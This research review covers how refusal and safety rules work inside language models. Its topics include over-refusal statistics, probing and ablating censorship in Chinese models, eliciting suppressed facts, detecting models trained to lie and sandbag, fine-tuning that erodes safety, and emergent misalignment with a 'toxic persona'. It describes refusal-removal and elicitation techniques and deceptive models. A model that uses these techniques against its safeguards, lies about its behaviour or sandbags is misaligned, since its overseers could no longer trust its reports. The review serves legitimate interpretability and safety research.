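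Alarming words seem to be one cause of over-refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused 59% of harmless prompts containing such words, even though a probe for harm gave them an average score of only 0.23. Harmful prompts without alarming words scored 0.98, and the model refused all of them. The over-refusals had also made the harm and refusal directions look more separate than they were. After controlling for wording, the author withdrew an earlier claim that refusal responds to something other than harm.

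Training a model to refuse more often can make over-refusal worse. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, instead trains the model to link refusal more closely to harm. The training penalises low readings along either the harm direction or the refusal direction on harmful requests, and positive readings on harmless ones. It applies similar penalties while the model writes its reply, because a model sometimes recognises harm in its own answer after missing it in the request.

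The table compares HARC with other methods. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test, that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the average success rate of four types of attack.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B: over-refusal | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11% | 43% | 9% | 63% |
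| Examples of refusals | 24% | 16% | 34% | 26% |
| Preference training | 49% | 7% | 17% | 32% |
| RepBend, which alters internal representations | 88% | 8% | 100% | 2% |
| HARC | 4% | 9% | 3% | 13% |

With RepBend, Qwen almost never complied with harmful requests, but only because it refused nearly everything. HARC reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal, although Llama did slightly worse on a second over-refusal test, going from 7% to 8%. HARC helps least when the model does not recognise the harm, because there is then no judgement to connect to the rule.

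The success of HARC suggests that developers should not try to make refusal independent of the judgement of harm. They want the judgement to determine whether the model refuses, without the refusal rule changing the judgement. Cutting feedback creates a similar one-way influence in a statistical model. HARC does not guarantee that the influence runs only one way, because its training adjusts both the harm and refusal readings and brings their directions closer together. An auditor may then find it harder to tell whether a high harm reading means that the model has recognised harm or only that it is about to refuse.

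## Political censorship in open-weight Chinese models

A model's judgement of harm is hard to check because what counts as harm depends partly on values. Political censorship in Chinese language models is easier to test. The censored events, such as the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, are well documented, and the Chinese government has published the rule behind the censorship. Several Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Researchers can therefore study whether the rule has changed the information these models contain or only the answers they give.

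*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release.

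Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

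A false answer like this could arise in two ways. The rule may stop the model from stating a fact it has learned. Or censorship may have removed the fact from the model's training text, so the answer is a reasonable conclusion from filtered evidence. Pan and Xu think training data can't be the whole explanation. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, and that gap shrank on less sensitive topics. Their study is observational, so it can't prove that the regulations caused the refusals. Training data may well contribute, since even American models show a difference between languages. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

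### Why a perfect probe proves little

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined the internals of nine open-weight models from five developers. Eight of the models were Chinese, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was included for comparison. Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on censored topics from 24 similar prompts on other topics. In all nine models, the probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested.

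This sounds like strong evidence that the models represent political sensitivity, but probes for food versus technology were also 100% accurate. So were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, at nearly every layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Simple algebra explains why. Let xᵢ be the list of activations for prompt i, and let yᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on its label. A perfect probe needs weights w such that

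w · xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 48

Each prompt gives one equation, and w has 4,096 unknowns. If no prompt's activations are a weighted sum of the others', a solution exists for every labelling, including nonsensical ones. Perfect accuracy on the prompts used to fit w is therefore not evidence of what the model represents.

A better test is to train the probe on five censored topics and test it on a sixth. With shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out prompts fell to about 50%. With the true labels, accuracy was between 94% and 100% at the best layer in the eight models tested this way. These models therefore seem to have a general representation of politically sensitive topics. The figures are somewhat inflated, because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results and each held-out topic had only two to eight prompts. Averaged over a fixed range of layers, accuracy was 79% for GLM-4, from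 the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83% for Phi.

A model can represent which topics are politically sensitive without having a rule to censor them. The probe scored 99% at its best layer on Phi, which Microsoft had no reason to train on Chinese censorship. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also recognises the topics but refused none of the English prompts and only 6% of the Chinese ones. A successful probe shows an auditor that the model can tell which topics are sensitive, but the auditor still needs other evidence about how the model handles those topics and what it believes about the events.

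### Removing the political direction

Frank removed the political direction from the activations of four models to find out whether the representation affects behaviour. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but did not start giving correct answers. When asked about Tiananmen Square, it sometimes wrote about Pearl Harbor. The table compares this with removing the model's safety direction, which Frank found using harmful and harmless requests.

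| Qwen3-8B's answers | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Filler that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal or evasion | 1% | 58% |
| Accurate or partly accurate | 1% | 13% |

The other three models, GLM-4, Phi and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, named no wrong events when Frank removed their political directions. Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores the rule together with knowledge of the topic, while the other models store them separately. If so, only Qwen3-8B fails the test of separate change.

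The result for Qwen has another possible explanation. Frank's method subtracts α times the activations' reading along the direction, so that

new reading = (1 − α) × old reading

Setting α to 1 would remove the direction exactly, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen. These values reverse the reading and, at 20, make it 19 times as large. The model may have written about Pearl Harbor because the intervention pushed it far from the subject of Tiananmen, even if the rule and the facts are separate. Large interventions do not always have this effect, since changing the safety direction produced no wrong events. A test with α equal to 1 would help show whether the larger values caused the error.

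The evidence that the other three models separate the rule from the facts is also weak, because they refused only 4–10% of sensitive prompts before the intervention and so had little censorship to remove. In a sample of 32 answers from the three models, removing the political direction reduced evasive answers from six to four and increased accurate answers from 15 to 17. Removing the safety direction instead gave 25 accurate or partly accurate answers, compared with 24 for the political direction and 20 with no intervention. The experiment suggests that the intervention did not damage these models' knowledge, but it hardly tests whether a strong rule can be removed without such damage.

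The results also depend on which prompts define the direction. A direction based only on Tiananmen eliminated Qwen's refusals on that subject, while one based on eight topics reduced its refusals across those topics only from about 24% to 18%. In the later study of attention heads that trigger or amplify refusals, Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused 9 of 120 political prompts and consistently refused only those about Tiananmen. Its rule may therefore be closer to a set of topic-specific refusals than to a general ban on sensitive politics.

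In GLM-4, the apparent relationship between censorship and safety depended on the choice of prompts. Frank found a cosine similarity of 0.93 between the political and safety directions in an early layer using a narrow set of political prompts, but only 0.16 using a broader set, with a confidence interval that included zero. Using too few prompts can also inflate the similarity. In Yi, it was 0.83 when Frank estimated the safety direction from eight pairs of prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs.

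In Qwen3-8B, the political and safety directions are nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of about 0.05, yet Frank reports that removing the safety direction also weakened political censorship.

### Refusals are a poor measure of censorship

Frank's human review of 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese shows that counting refusals, as an auditor without access to a model's activations might do, can be badly misleading. Reviewers could place an answer in more than one category.

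| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Judged by refusals, GLM-4 would be the most censored of the four models, although it was by far the most accurate.

Refusals can also disappear while censorship remains. Frank used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the slant of answers to 16 Chinese prompts, from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure government talking points.

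| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, refusals fell from 25% to zero while the slant rose to the maximum. Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. But the refusal rate did not fall steadily, and with 16 prompts, a single answer changes it by about 6 percentage points.

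The slant scores are approximate too. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. But Gemini gave all the models scores of about 1 for comparable questions about Western events, such as the shootings at Kent State University, so a general tendency to over-report slant cannot explain the whole difference.

Frank's larger survey of 46 models shows how unreliable small samples are. It compared how often each model censored questions about China and matching questions about the West. With eight prompts of each kind, the gap between the two rates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points, but with 32 it was only 9. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74.

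In a more controlled study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese models for help with lawful, non-violent political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. The American models in the study refused 23% of requests set in China and 0% of those set in the foreign democracy.

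The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (60%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33%). They even refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of helping with them, three models always did so, and they correctly labelled 95% of the requests as not mobilising people. The models' classifications were therefore more precise than their refusal rule, much as a chat model can classify a request as harmless and still refuse it.

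Counting only refusals missed much of this censorship in Chinese, because the models often redirected users to official channels or gave heavily qualified answers instead. These deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform's content filter as refusals, so their results do not show how much of the rule is in the models' weights and how much is in separate software.

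### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026) tested directly whether censored models retain the facts. They wrote 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and used an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. They then tried to get two Qwen3 models to output those facts. Because they had chosen questions that tended to produce false answers, the results do not measure how often the models answer falsely in general.

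Three methods worked best:

- **Plain-text completion.** The researchers wrote a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" avoids the question, and let the model continue from the words "Unbiased AI:".
- **Examples in the prompt.** They placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model on examples of honest behaviour that had nothing to do with the censored topics.

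| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts stated per answer | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts stated per answer | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 14% | 45% |
| Plain-text completion | 54% | 17% | 29% | 29% |
| Examples in the prompt | 72% | 21% | 34% | 48% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55% | 33% | 52% | 37% |
| Refusal direction removed | 61% | 23% | 25% | 58% |

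The last row gives a reason not to measure censorship by counting refusals. Removing the refusal direction from the smaller model reduced its refusals from 18% to under 1%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%. The rule against answering is at least partly separate from the tendency to answer falsely, and removing the rule can expose more of that tendency.

The smaller model answered each question ten times. Originally, it stated 26% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. After honesty fine-tuning, this rose to 73%. None of the fine-tuning data mentioned the sensitive topics, so the model must already have learned these facts, and the rule had suppressed much more of its knowledge than it had removed.

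Some of these methods seem to work by weakening the rule, without making the model more honest in general. For example, filling the prompt with random conversations helped even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. In the plain-text method, a model that continues the words of an "Unbiased AI" may be predicting what such a speaker would write. Its answer then shows that it has the information, but not that it believes it. This is less of a concern with honesty fine-tuning, where the model answers as itself.

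The two methods that need no access to the weights also worked on much larger models. The table shows the share of facts that each model got right over ten answers.

| Model | No method | Plain-text completion | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 87% | 92% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 81% | 67% |

No method eliminated false answers or drew out as many facts as GPT-4.1 mini stated (98%). The experiments cannot show whether the models never learned the missing facts or learned them but still suppress them, so censorship may have distorted some of the models' beliefs as well as their answers.

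DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning provides some evidence of what the model considers before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this reasoning with the final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, which could explain part of the difference.

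### Can a model detect its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could identify their own false answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers correctly flagged and the share of true answers correctly accepted. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model judges the answer | 92% | 96% |
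| Censored model judges it as another model's answer | 86% | 83% |
| Censored model judges it as its own answer | 75% | 34% |
| Probe trained to tell whether the user had asked for accurate or false statements | 71% | 83% |

The smaller model did well when the answer was presented as another model's, but worse than chance when asked whether it had made inaccurate statements. It flagged 52% of its true answers and only 21% of its false ones. The facts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model responds to questions about its own behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask a censored model to check an answer without revealing that the model wrote it.

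These results may make lie detection look easier than it is. The researchers left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false. More importantly, the censored facts are public knowledge, so a model can check an answer much as it would check any other text. If a model denies having a hidden aim, an auditor has no such facts to compare with the denial.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) studied that harder case by building 13 models that hide something about their own behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. The models reveal the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers, which is evidence that they know the denial is false. Two kinds of probe and a method based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 81–85% on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only 50–65% on the models trained to lie.

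A separate model that read the written reasoning did better, at 82%. But this was partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose written reasoning revealed their secrets. A model that hid its reasoning would be harder to catch.

Cooney and colleagues also question whether earlier experiments tested lying at all. They reviewed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat it as a reflex. Censored models avoid some of this doubt because they sometimes state the truth without intervention. A more general problem is whether a detector can ever establish a model's beliefs without independent access to the truth.

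### Training for political neutrality

Rules about political speech do not have to favour a government. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has an original version, trained only to predict text, and an Instruct version, trained further to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. When completing a sentence about abortion or Medicare, the original often takes a side, while the Instruct version sets out several perspectives. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asked whether the further training had removed the model's representation of partisanship or only stopped the model from expressing it.

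Tam had earlier trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Using the Instruct version's activations, the probe scored a Republican's tweet higher than a Democrat's about 94% of the time. So although this version writes neutrally, its activations still contain information about partisan language.

Tam then ran 84 unfinished sentences through both versions. The original's scores on the partisan scale ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct version's from −0.01 to 0.39. Five features that matched recognisable political arguments were occasionally active in the original but never in the Instruct version. When Tam artificially activated two of them, the original wrote more partisan text and the Instruct version stayed balanced.

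Tam concludes that training cut the connection between the partisan representation and the model's output. But when Tam steered the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction instead of along single features, it reversed its position on political issues, which suggests that training only weakened the connection. Training also seems to have changed the activations themselves, since the political features were inactive before Tam intervened.

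The study covers only one model, and Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct version, so the original model's scores may not measure partisanship in the same way. The Instruct version's scores averaged 0.17, on the Republican side of the scale, even though its answers were balanced. About two thirds of that came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Much of the rest came from a feature for formal, numbered text, which Republicans used more often in the tweets. An auditor who relied on the probe alone could have mistaken a writing style for a political bias.

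Tam suggests that the neutrality could break down in long conversations, as the model picks up signs of the user's politics and its activations move in that direction. The experiments did not test this because they used single, unfinished sentences. An auditor could test it by having the same model discuss an issue at length with users from each party and comparing its later answers.

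## What further training does to a model's rules

After a model has learned its rules, its developers or their customers often fine-tune it on something else, such as program code or medical notes. This changes the same weights that hold the rules. The fourth test of separation, persistence, is whether the rules remain after this further training.

Further training can weaken a model's rules even when the data is harmless. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models harmful requests and scored the replies from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 1 (full and usable compliance). The average score rose from 0.03 to 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.09 to 0.20 in Qwen 2.5 14B, and from 0.10 to 0.22 in Qwen 2.5 32B.

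### The search for a safety subspace

Fine-tuning adds an update to each matrix of weights. Singular value decomposition splits an update into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. If the training that taught a model its safety rules had used only a few directions, these would form a "safety subspace". Developers could then protect the rules by removing the part of every later update that lies in this subspace. Several proposed defences work this way.

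There was some reason to expect such a subspace. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) report that training Llama 2 7B on human preferences shifted its later activations almost entirely along one direction. They take this as a sign that the training changed the model's behaviour and not its beliefs.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each original model's weights from those of its aligned version, which its developer had trained to be helpful and harmless:

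Δ_aligned = W_aligned − W_original

If the columns of a matrix U are the k leading directions of this difference, any later update Δ splits into two parts:

part inside the subspace = U Uᵀ Δ

part outside the subspace = Δ − U Uᵀ Δ

The researchers built a second subspace by training the original models only on safe answers, in case the first one mixed safety with general helpfulness. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on harmful examples, or on a mixture that was 20% harmful.

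The share of an update that lay inside the alignment subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace, just as it did for random subspaces. This was true for both harmful and mathematical training, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain much of a harmful update and little of a mathematical one. But the alignment directions did have unusually strong effects. Keeping only the part of a mathematical update that lay along them improved the model's mathematics more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with a harmful update made the model more harmful.

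The table shows the results for the mixed data when the researchers kept half of the directions. Each cell gives accuracy on mathematics problems, then harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Half kept: alignment directions | Half kept: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
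| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

In the two smaller models, the alignment directions accounted for more of both the useful learning and the harm. In the largest, they accounted for nearly half of the increase in harmfulness but only a seventh of the gain in mathematics. Removing the alignment directions did not help either, because mathematical performance fell more than when the researchers removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply the ones where any training has the most effect, so directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour.

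A safety subspace might still exist elsewhere. To look for one, the researchers measured the overlap between the leading directions of two updates. They added up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, then divided by the size of the smaller set, which gives 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe, so a shared safety subspace should make their updates overlap the most. But the greatest overlap was between harmful and mathematical training, or between safety and mathematical training when the researchers used the models trained only on safe answers.

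They found no safety subspace in the activations either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from harmless prompts. This result is compatible with the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, because the overlap measure compares only the directions in which activations vary most. Activations from two groups of prompts can vary in the same ways and still differ by a small, constant amount along some other direction, and a probe can use that difference to tell the groups apart.

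### A small set of weights for harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights instead of directions. They collected harmful answers from each model and estimated, for every weight, how much less probable those answers would become if that weight were zero. They then pruned the weights with the largest estimated effect, meaning they set them to zero, except for any that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

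Pruning 0.0005–0.001% of the weights made harmful answers much rarer, even when the researchers had disabled the model's refusals. A pruned model that couldn't refuse often produced incoherent text. Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

This separation seems to come mostly from safety training. In one test, pruning that lowered trivia scores by no more than five percentage points reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 48% in the version trained just to predict text. In OLMo 3 7B, with refusals disabled and a limit of ten points, the reduction rose from 39% after training on example answers to 94% after preference training. But each stage also involves more training in general, so the comparison does not isolate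 the effect of safety training.

Pruning left much of the models' understanding of harm in place. When asked why a request was harmful, Llama gave explanations that scored 4.2 out of 5 after pruning and 4.6 before. But the pruned model called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and refused 70% of innocent questions about personal finance, up from 2%, so pruning does not fully pass the test of separate change. Factual knowledge was even harder to isolate. Pruning the weights most important for trivia also weakened the models' other abilities.

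Pruned models also kept more of their safety during later training on ordinary data.

| Model | Harmfulness before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Training on harmful examples brought back much of the lost ability, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

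### Why the two results are compatible

Ponkshe and colleagues studied where training moves the weights and found safety entangled with everything else. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the weights an ability depends on, and found that harmful generation depends on a tiny, distinct set. The studies also differ in subject, because the ability to write harmful answers is not the same as the rule against writing them.

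A small set of weights does not necessarily form a small subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0005–0.001% of the weights is 40,000 to 80,000, or an average of a few hundred in each of the model's 224 main matrices. If they are scattered over different rows and columns, it could take hundreds of directions to describe them. They would also make up so little of an update that ranking directions by size would probably miss them.

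Model size may matter too. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful generation from other abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and could do so only with a significant trade-off in one with 7 billion. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested no models that large.

The two results suggest that shielding a subspace will probably block useful learning as well as harmful learning. Removing a forbidden ability may have a longer-lasting effect than adding a rule against using it, but the removal can make the model overcautious on related subjects.

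### Rules as weakly supported habits

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why safety rules fade so easily. It starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for text to which a model gives probability p, so better predictions mean shorter files. Because a model has limited capacity, it compresses its whole training set best by giving priority to the largest part.

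They consider a model trained on a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and an even smaller new one. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses both of the older ones less well, but at different rates:

rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k × rate of loss on pretraining data

k = size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull.

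A simple count shows how the safety rule resembles a weak prior. Suppose a model learns one habit from 1,000 examples and another from 1,000,000, and follows each as often as its examples do. If it then sees 100 examples that contradict each habit, it will follow the first 91% of the time, down from 100%, and the second 99.99% of the time. The safety rule is like the first habit, and general knowledge of language and the world is like the second.

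But the theorem assumes the model learned all three datasets together. In real training, the model learns them in order, and the latest data can have a large influence. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments support the general idea better than the exact relation. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions' text may also just be easier to predict.

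In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B to write positive film reviews, then trained them on negative ones. The models' scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to behaviour learned in pretraining. Models trained for safe conversation and then on unsafe examples followed the same pattern. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

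However, models that had seen more positive examples also fell faster and ended up lower. On a simple count of examples, having more of them would make a habit harder to overturn, and the theorem's relation to data size seems to predict the same. So a weak prior describes well why a rule gives way before general knowledge does, but adding more examples of the rule may not make it last.

### Emergent misalignment

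Returning a model to pretraining would make it less consistently safe, but not obviously malicious. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can make a model malicious. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks paired with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it after training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The researchers also rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned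 too. A reward is a number, with no malicious text to imitate, so the model probably already had some representation of this kind of behaviour.

The purpose of the training examples also matters. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when they trained models on insecure code framed as educational.

### Training examples as evidence about the speaker

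The contrast suggests that a model treats its training examples as evidence about what kind of speaker it should be. Someone who slips security flaws into code without warning is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is doing what the teacher asked. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same kind of inference in models that predict text.

The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the prior odds of a malicious speaker are 1 to a million, and a malicious speaker is 1% more likely than an ordinary one to produce each example. If the examples were independent, about 1,390 of them would bring the odds to even, since 1.01¹³⁹⁰ is about a million. When the user has asked for insecure code, both speakers would supply it, so the ratio is close to 1 and even 6,000 examples change the odds little.

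Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by breaking GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looking for those that became more active after the harmful training. One, which they call the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made such answers less common. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy" persona.

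The type of bad advice also affected the result. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were slightly more misaligned overall. This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of speaker would give the advice, because absurd advice could come from a comedian, while plausible but wrong advice suggests someone who wants to deceive.

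When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in the training data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. Correct examples seem to count as evidence that the assistant is an ordinary one. The toxic-persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the model did not yet misbehave in any test, so an auditor might use it as an early warning.

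The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the health advice corrected the model's general character more than its coding habit, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

### Other explanations for emergent misalignment

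*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning may strengthen some traits while eroding safety training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that it strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all the models tested, while weakening those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

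*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, a conference abstract of the pruning study, proposes another possibility, that fine-tuning reuses the weights for harmful answers. But in the full paper, pruning those weights before fine-tuning only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Pruning a different set, identified from the answers of misaligned models, worked much better. The models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, so that habit is at least partly separable from its broader effects. Pruning weights identified using bad advice on one subject often worked for another subject too, as it would if the different kinds of training led the model towards a similar persona.

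Drake and Eberstadt found in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the method of fine-tuning also affects whether it draws on a misaligned persona. In one experiment, removing a persona direction throughout training cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. In another, steering a smaller model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, possibly because training adjusted the weights to counteract the steering and the adjustment remained after the steering stopped. The second experiment used a single training run for each condition.

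### Requests and warnings in training data

In inoculation prompting, developers who have to train a model on data with an unwanted trait add an instruction to show that trait, such as a request for insecure code. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction explains the bad behaviour in the training data, the model should learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction rather than with its own character.

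The educational version of Betley and colleagues' experiment supports this reasoning, but it does not show that the model loses the ability to write insecure code or will never write it unasked. The instruction might also become a trigger, so that the model behaves well in ordinary tests and badly when a prompt resembles the one used in training. An auditor would need to test the model with both kinds of prompt.

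A warning can fail in cases where a request works. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on several kinds of material about insecure code and measured how often the model then wrote insecure code.

| Training material | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
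| Descriptions of security flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references, such as stories about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. But all these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With so few, the test could have missed a reduction in insecure code of as much as 25 percentage points. The result is therefore stronger evidence that warnings don't prevent the model from learning the insecure code than that they have no effect. The experiment also tested only programming, and only on a small model.

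Enkhbayar argues that the model learned which text follows which, without understanding why the code was there. Every output of the warning-trained model included the warning. In a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, the same internal features were active whether or not insecure code came with a warning. Asking for secure code in the prompt did not help, and neither did switching off four related features while the model ran. Fine-tuning with those features switched off reduced the rate of insecure code to zero but made the model modestly worse at programming.

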